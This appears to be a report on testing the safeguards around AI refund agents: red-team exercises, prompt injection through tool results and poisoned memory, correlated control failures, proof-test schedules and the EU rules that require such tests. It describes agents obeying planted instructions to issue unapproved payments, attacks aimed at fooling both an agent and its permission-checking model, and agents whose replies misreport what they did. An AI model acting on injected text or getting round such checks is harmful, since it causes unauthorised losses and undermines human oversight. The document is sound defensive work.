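The control plane stopped 48 of the 52 attempts that reached it, or 92%. The retailer could report that it stopped 98% of all attacks, but that figure includes 148 attempts that tested only the model.

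Employees reviewing the approval queue rejected 12 bad refunds but reported only two, so the attacker could keep trying without anyone looking for a pattern. A button marked "reject and report" might help more than further training.

When one control stops an attempt, the controls behind it go untested. The policy engine blocked 30 requests, so nobody knows whether an employee would have caught them. The team can replay those 30 in staging with the relevant rule switched off. If most then succeed, the retailer has been relying on the policy engine alone to stop such requests.

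If no attempt succeeds, the team may have been bad at attacking. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, describes an attempt to test its defence with an adaptive attack tool. The tool never got a useful signal to learn from, so the paper does not count the result as evidence of robustness. The retailer can check its own red team by giving it a copy of the system with one control secretly weakened. If the team cannot break that copy either, its failure against the real system is only weak evidence of robustness.

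Each success should become a repeatable test:

1. Save the original attack and the state of the agents' memory, then confirm that it works again.
2. Find the request that caused the payment, and send it straight to the gateway without the model.
3. Add a similar legitimate refund that should go through.
4. Write several variations, and keep some of them from the developers until they have finished the repair.
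5. Let the red team attack the repaired control.

The hidden variations help catch repairs that block only the exact attack the team used. Once the team has used them to check a repair, they become fixed tests, which developers can tune to like any others.

### With and without warning

An informed test, in which staff know the dates and perhaps the planned attacks, is best for finding faults in the software. Engineers can watch the logs as the attack happens, explain why a control failed and step in if a test starts to affect real customers. But their response times will be unrealistically fast, because they know to expect an attack.

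Testing without telling staff shows whether they notice the attack among ordinary alerts and are confident enough to stop the agents. It is riskier than a test they know about, because they may shut down the whole refund service or call the police. As in a surprise key drill, one manager and the payment provider need to know beforehand.

It makes sense to run the informed test first and fix what it finds, such as an alarm that was never connected, before surprising the on-call staff. The second test should use new variations of the attack, or staff will recognise it from the first. The retailer should report the two response times separately, because an average of three minutes with warning and three hours without would not describe either situation.

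### A guide and a tool

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) is a free checklist for people who already know how to test software security. Huang (2025) led the work, with contributors from the alliance, an industry association, and from the OWASP AI Exchange, a security community. It covers 12 types of threat, and three parts of it bear directly on the control plane:

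| Area | What the guide has testers do |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | Send commands with forged credentials; try to use temporary permissions for other tasks or after the task ends; check that the control plane is isolated from the place where agents run |
| Human oversight | Push a system past its limits; suppress or delay the alerts; delay the person's answer and see whether the system escalates; cut the communication channels |
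| Emergency stops | Simulate outages and compromised agents; check that the shutdown starts, that critical systems survive it and that a quarantined agent behaves properly after its return |

This is a good list of things to try, and unusually, it covers late or missing human answers. But many of the steps are to "evaluate" or "assess" a mechanism, with no definition of failure, so the retailer would have to write its own claims with effects and time limits. Huang suggests four measurements: response time, the share of attempts that succeed, time to containment and the number of undetected malicious actions.

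Several of the guide's example prompts ask an agent to skip an approval step, which tests the model more than the approval gate.

The same gap appears in PyRIT, a free Microsoft toolkit that automates red-teaming. It sends hostile prompts to a model, adjusts them over several turns and scores the replies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) compared the toolkit with the guide and found it strong at this work. However, PyRIT does not run agents or check whether the surrounding system enforces its rules. In its tests, an agent's "role" or "permission" is part of the simulated conversation and involves no real access control.

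PyRIT covers more than 95% of core red-teaming tasks and 40% of system-level validation, according to the evaluation. The 40% figure seems too high for a control plane, because PyRIT cannot observe a tool call without extra software, let alone a refusal at the gateway.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) gives the example of an agent that replies, "I will disable the firewall." PyRIT can score the reply but does not check whether the agent tried to disable the firewall. At the retailer, scoring only the replies could produce mistakes in both directions. An agent might announce a refund that the gateway had refused, or decline a refund request it had already paid. The alliance advises recording the tool calls and comparing them with the replies.

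### Controls that fail together

Suppose the retailer has two checks on false return claims above $500. A fraud filter catches 90% of them in its own test, and an employee catches 70%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 3% of false claims (0.1 × 0.3). The correct calculation is:

chance that both miss = chance that the filter misses × chance that the employee misses what the filter missed

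The second factor is 30% only if the claims that fool the filter are no harder for the employee to catch than other false claims. But both checks rely on the same warehouse record to tell whether the chair came back. If that record is wrong, the filter passes the claim and the employee has no reason to reject it. An attacker who discovers this will exploit it every time, but even if only 5 false claims in 100 come with a false warehouse record, both checks will miss at least those five, more than the predicted three.

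Separate tests could easily miss the problem, because each would pair a false claim with an accurate warehouse record.

A shared credential can have the same effect. Suppose the approval queue and the alert console accept the same administrator login. In separate tests, the queue holds every unapproved refund and the console shows every alert. But anyone who steals the login can approve a refund and then close the alert about it. An expired password could also leave staff unable to approve refunds or see alerts.

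Progent has a shared data source of this kind, because the language model that can update its permissions during a task reads the same tool results as the agent. Hostile text in those results could therefore mislead the agent into requesting an action and the other model into permitting it. Narisetty and colleagues designed their adaptive attack to do both, but it failed, possibly because the harmless-looking wording meant to persuade the other model also made the agent less likely to obey. A shared source does not guarantee a joint failure, but it is sensible for a red team to test for one.

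To find other cases, the retailer can list the credentials, data, software and people that each control needs, then test whatever appears more than once:

| Shared part | Controls that need it | Joint test in staging |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse record | Fraud filter, employee's review | Enter a false return and request the refund |
| Administrator login | Approval queue, alert console | Give the red team the login; in a separate test, disable it |
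| Language model | Poisoned-context detector, case summaries for approvers | Take items the detector missed and see whether the summaries repeat their false claims |
| On-call employee | Approvals, alerts, stop command | Raise an alert while the approval queue is full |

Some sharing is reasonable, since a small company cannot have a different person for every control. Where the possible loss is large, one of the two controls can use another source. For example, the employee could check the delivery company's scan of the returned chair instead of the warehouse record. The retailer should first find out where the warehouse gets its data, because if the warehouse system automatically copies the delivery company's scans, both controls would still depend on the same scan.

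## How much a passed test shows and when to repeat it

Once the retailer has fixed the problems the red team found, most of its tests will pass. How much those passes show depends on how many different situations the tests covered and how much the system has changed since.

### Counting clean trials

Suppose a control wrongly allows a share p of the bad requests it receives. If the trials are independent, the chance that it refuses n requests in a row is (1 − p)^n. At p = 5%, a control would refuse 59 in a row only 4.8% of the time. So a tester who sees 59 refusals and no failures can rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. Lower rates take many more trials:

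| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The detector test used 30,000 harmless items because 3/30,000 is 1 in 10,000.

An approval gate that passes 59 trials without a failure could still fail just under 5% of the time. If 200 bad refund requests reach it in a year, it would let almost ten of them through.

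If one trial fails, the tester needs 93 trials in total to rule out a 5% failure rate. The tester should fix the number of trials in advance. If testing continues until 59 trials in a row succeed, even a control that fails 5% of the time will eventually pass, after about 390 trials on average. After a repair, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different version of the control.

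### Why the trials have to differ

If the gateway applies a fixed rule, the same unapproved $640 refund will get the same answer every time. Sending it 59 times shows little more than sending it once, though it may expose a fault in one of the four gateways.

To use the 3/n limit, the tester has to draw requests at random from the kind the claim covers, with different amounts, orders, agents and gateways. Sixty requests built from six templates count as between 6 and 60 independent trials, so the upper limit could be anywhere from 5% to 39%.

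Repetition is more useful for a control that relies on a language model, because the control's verdict may change from run to run. If it refuses one request 59 times, the result puts an upper bound on the estimated failure rate for that request, but not for any other. If the control caches its verdicts, as AgentBouncer does, the tester also has to clear the cache between trials, or the later trials could repeat the first answer.

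This arithmetic does not apply to an adaptive attacker, who chooses requests that work. Even if Oathpost's original 186 test cases had been random and had all passed, giving an upper limit of 1.6%, an agent that knew about the large-number fault could have triggered it every time.

### Proof tests

A pass also goes out of date. Chemical plants have long had this problem, because many of their safety devices sit idle until an emergency. A jammed shut-off valve looks like a working valve, just as a broken approval gate looks like a working gate. Engineers therefore run periodic proof tests to reveal hidden faults. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator (HSE), explains that the chance of an undetected fault grows until someone finds and repairs it.

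Suppose a control breaks silently r times a year on average, and staff test it every T years and repair any fault at once. Just after a test, the chance that it is broken is zero. Just before the next test, the chance is about rT. The average over the interval is half of that:

average chance that the control is broken when needed ≈ rT / 2

With r = 0.2, or one break every five years, yearly tests give 10% and quarterly tests give 2.5%.

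Those figures assume that the test finds every fault. Suppose instead that the retailer's quarterly test covers 70% of faults, and a more thorough test every two years finds the rest:

(0.7 × 0.2 × 0.25 / 2) + (0.3 × 0.2 × 2 / 2) = 1.75% + 6% = 7.75%

Most of the remaining risk comes from faults that the quarterly test cannot find, so running it more often barely helps. A weekly test with the same coverage would lower the figure only to about 6.1%, while a quarterly test that covered 90% of faults would lower it to 4.25%. Merten (2025) notes in *Safety* that engineers often misunderstand or overlook this coverage.

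HSE gives several reasons why proof tests miss faults. Testing would destroy some parts, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder. Staff cannot test others in the usual way while the plant is running, and a poor method can miss a fault in one of several duplicate parts. Similarly, the retailer cannot try the stop command on the whole live fleet without halting real refunds, and a single test refund passes through only one of the four gateways.

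To estimate coverage, the retailer can plant 20 different faults in a staging copy, one at a time, and run the quarterly test after planting each one. If the test finds 14, its coverage is roughly 70%, although the true figure could plausibly be between 48% and 85%. The estimate applies only to the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

The calculation can also set the test schedule. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* quotes the process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, which bases the frequency of proof tests on the average chance of failure. With r = 0.2 and a test that found everything, the retailer would need to test about every five weeks to keep that chance at 1%.

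### Why the rate is hard to know

The formula depends on several assumptions. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, write that a perfect test takes place under the same conditions as a real emergency and reveals every hidden failure. The test must also leave the control working, which it fails to do if a tester switches the policy engine to LOG_ONLY for a trial and forgets to switch it back.

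The formula also assumes that bad requests arrive at random times, but an attacker may try the approval gate every day. With r = 0.2, the gate will break at some point in about 18% of years, and when it does, such an attacker will probably get through before the next quarterly test.

Another assumption is that faults occur at a steady rate. This is reasonable for a valve that corrodes, but software mostly breaks when someone changes it or something it depends on. Suppose the retailer makes one change a week and 1 in 50 changes breaks the gate. Then r is about 1 a year, and quarterly tests leave the gate broken 13% of the time. A test after every change could catch the same faults within minutes.

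The retailer's own history is little help in estimating r. If a control runs for y years without breaking, the 95% upper limit on r is about 3/y, so two clean years show only that r is below 1.5 a year. Lowering the limit to 0.2 would take 15 clean years, and by then the retailer would have replaced its models, rules and gateways many times. Combining the records of all four gateways helps only if the gateways fail independently, and copies of the same software often fail together.

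The figures are therefore more useful for comparing schedules than for predicting losses. Doubling r roughly doubles every result above, but better coverage still helps more than running the same incomplete test more often.

### A schedule for the retailer

Changes should trigger most of the tests. Scheduled tests are for faults that appear without any change by the retailer, such as a full disk, a supplier's update or a payment credential that someone has copied into a script.

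| When | What to test |
|---|---|
| Any change to the gateway's code or settings | The unapproved and approved $640 refunds, in staging before the change and through every live gateway after it |
| New or changed rule | The rule examples and mutants, the solver's checks, replay, shadow mode and a split refund |
| New model | Planted items for the poisoned-context detector, the breaker's exposure if agents now work faster, and a new round of red-team attacks |
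| New tool | Routes around the gateway, cancellation, timeouts and whether the tool needs approval |
| Every day | One harmless unapproved refund through each live gateway, and a check that the monitor is receiving data |
| Every month | One chaos experiment, and planted requests in the approval queue |
| Every quarter | Revocation at the root, quarantine and an unannounced alert to on-call staff |
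| Every year | A key-theft drill, a full red-team exercise and the restoration of a backup |
| After an incident | The action that caused it, with variations |

The intervals are guesses based mostly on how long each test takes. A test refund takes seconds, while a key drill can take a whole morning. A retailer whose agents could move $50,000 at a time should test more often.

A new model should have its own row because it can invalidate earlier results even if the controls haven't changed. The leak that Khan found during approval pauses, for example, was far more common with some models than with others. If a provider updates a model without changing its name, the retailer should treat the update as a new model.

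*DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, describes a similar mix of tests for financial companies. They should test after larger changes, incidents and upgrades, and should test critical systems at least once a year.

### What to record

A pass applies only to the versions that took part in the test, so the record has to name them. For the approval gate, it might look like this:

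| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Without approval, a $640 refund does not leave the account within 48 hours |
| Result | Pass. No payment left, and the approved refund arrived |
| Stopped by | Approval gate, on gateway 3 |
| Versions | Gateway software, refund rules, refund agent and its model |
| Place and date | Production, December 1, 2026 |
| Tester | A named employee who did not build the gate |
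| Evidence | Bank statement, gateway log and the test's reference number |
| Valid until | The next change to any listed version, or December 2 |

The retailer also needs a log of changes. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017) requires one from algorithmic trading firms, whose programs place orders in financial markets. For each material change to its software, a firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. By comparing this log with its test records, the retailer can list every pass that no longer applies.

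### When a test fails

The retailer should decide in advance how to restrict its agents when a control fails a test. If the approval gate fails, agents could lose permission to issue refunds above $500, and employees could handle those by hand. If revocation fails, the credential service could issue credentials that last one minute instead of five. If nobody can tell what went wrong, all automatic payments should stop.

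The restriction must not depend on the broken part. A gateway that ignores missing approvals may also ignore a new $500 limit, so it is safer to set the limit at the payment provider. The tester should then send another $640 refund to check that the limit works.

The European Commission's trading rules require a system to disable itself after a strategy has run a set number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on. The retailer can follow this precedent by automatically restricting its agents after a failed test and requiring an employee to confirm that the repaired control has passed before lifting the restriction. An overdue test should trigger the same restriction after a short grace period, or a team could avoid a failure by never running the test.

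Sometimes a restriction would do more harm than the risk it reduces. In the revocation test, the translation agent kept its access for almost five minutes, and the retailer might reasonably accept that for a few weeks while the other firm fixes the delay. A senior manager who answers for the loss, such as the finance director, should decide whether to accept the risk, rather than the team that runs the agents. The record of the decision should include the largest loss expected, any temporary limits and an end date.

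Trading firms face a similar choice when a control blocks an order they still want to place. They may override the block only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified the request and a designated person has authorised it. Most of these conditions would also work for refunds.

### When testing becomes a ritual

A test programme has become a ritual when staff run the tests and file the results but nobody expects to learn anything. A failure then mostly makes trouble for the person who finds it. A programme can become a ritual if the inputs never change, everyone knows the test date in advance, or managers reward staff for the number of tests completed.

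A surprise test is harder to treat as a formality. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets standards for attack tests at financial companies, requires the tests to be kept secret because security staff would probably be more alert than usual if they expected one.

A year without a failed test could mean that the controls are very good or that the tests have stopped finding faults. A manager can check by secretly weakening one control in staging and seeing whether the scheduled test fails. If it still passes, the previous year's passes are also in doubt. The retailer should replace some of the test inputs every quarter and occasionally bring in outside testers.

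### What the law requires

Some of the rules in the table require a test, while others require only that a control exist.

| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | Binding since January 2018 | A way to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | Required every year |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Binding since January 2025 | Management of technology risks at financial companies | Required every year for critical systems, plus attack tests every three years at selected companies |
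| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Human oversight, including a way to stop the system | None specified in the article |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Same dates | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No regular test specified in the article |
| US key practices for AI incidents | Voluntary | Monitoring, shutdown and containment | Recommended |

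Under the trading rules, a firm must have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of its orders at any or all trading venues in an emergency. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order.

Every year the firm must assess its systems and write a report, which senior management approves and any internal audit department checks. As part of the assessment, it must test that its systems and controls, including the kill functionality, can withstand heavy trading. The tests use twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months and must not affect live trading, so the firm does not have to cancel live orders to prove that the kill functionality works. The retailer could also test at twice its peak load, because Airlock's instructions took much longer to arrive on busy machines than in the pilot runs.

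In February, the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a non-binding briefing for supervisors on testing and the use of AI in trading. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the trading rules do not explicitly mention AI, but that ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence in their yearly self-assessments.

DORA has the strongest testing requirements of the five. It requires independent testers, who may be employees if the company avoids conflicts of interest. Companies must also fix the weaknesses they find and check that the fixes work. Very small companies are exempt from these duties.

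Authorities also select some companies for threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate attackers who might realistically target the company. These tests take place on live systems at least every three years. A company that uses its own testers must hire outside ones for every third test, and the largest banks must always use outside testers.

The 2025 standards call for at least 12 weeks of active attack. If the testers get stuck, the few employees who know about the test can give them information or access so that they can move to the next stage and test the controls behind the one that stopped them. Afterwards, the testers and the defenders replay the attack together.

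At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the test met the requirements. The attestation does not mean that the company's defences held, so a customer who wants to know whether they did should ask for the findings.

The AI Act is weaker on testing. *Article 14* requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure, override its output, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. It sets no interval for testing the button. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before selling them, but those tests cannot show whether a customer's installation will still stop a year later.

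These obligations do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on July 27, 2026. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027 and to those built into products from August 2, 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessing compliance had made the rules more burdensome than expected.

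The retailer is probably not subject to any of these EU rules. It is not a financial company, and the stand-alone high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. But its payment provider may well be subject to DORA, so the retailer could ask what the provider has tested.

Official US guidance on agents is still developing. NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. It published a concept paper in August 2025. It also took comments until February 13, 2026 on an outline covering predictive AI, ahead of a first public draft. NIST is also publishing a series of blog posts on how agents prove their identity and get permission to act, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

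The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA come closest to the tests a control plane needs. But they define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. A refund agent that obeys a planted instruction would fall outside that definition, so a company that bases its test schedule on them has to add the poisoned-context tests itself.
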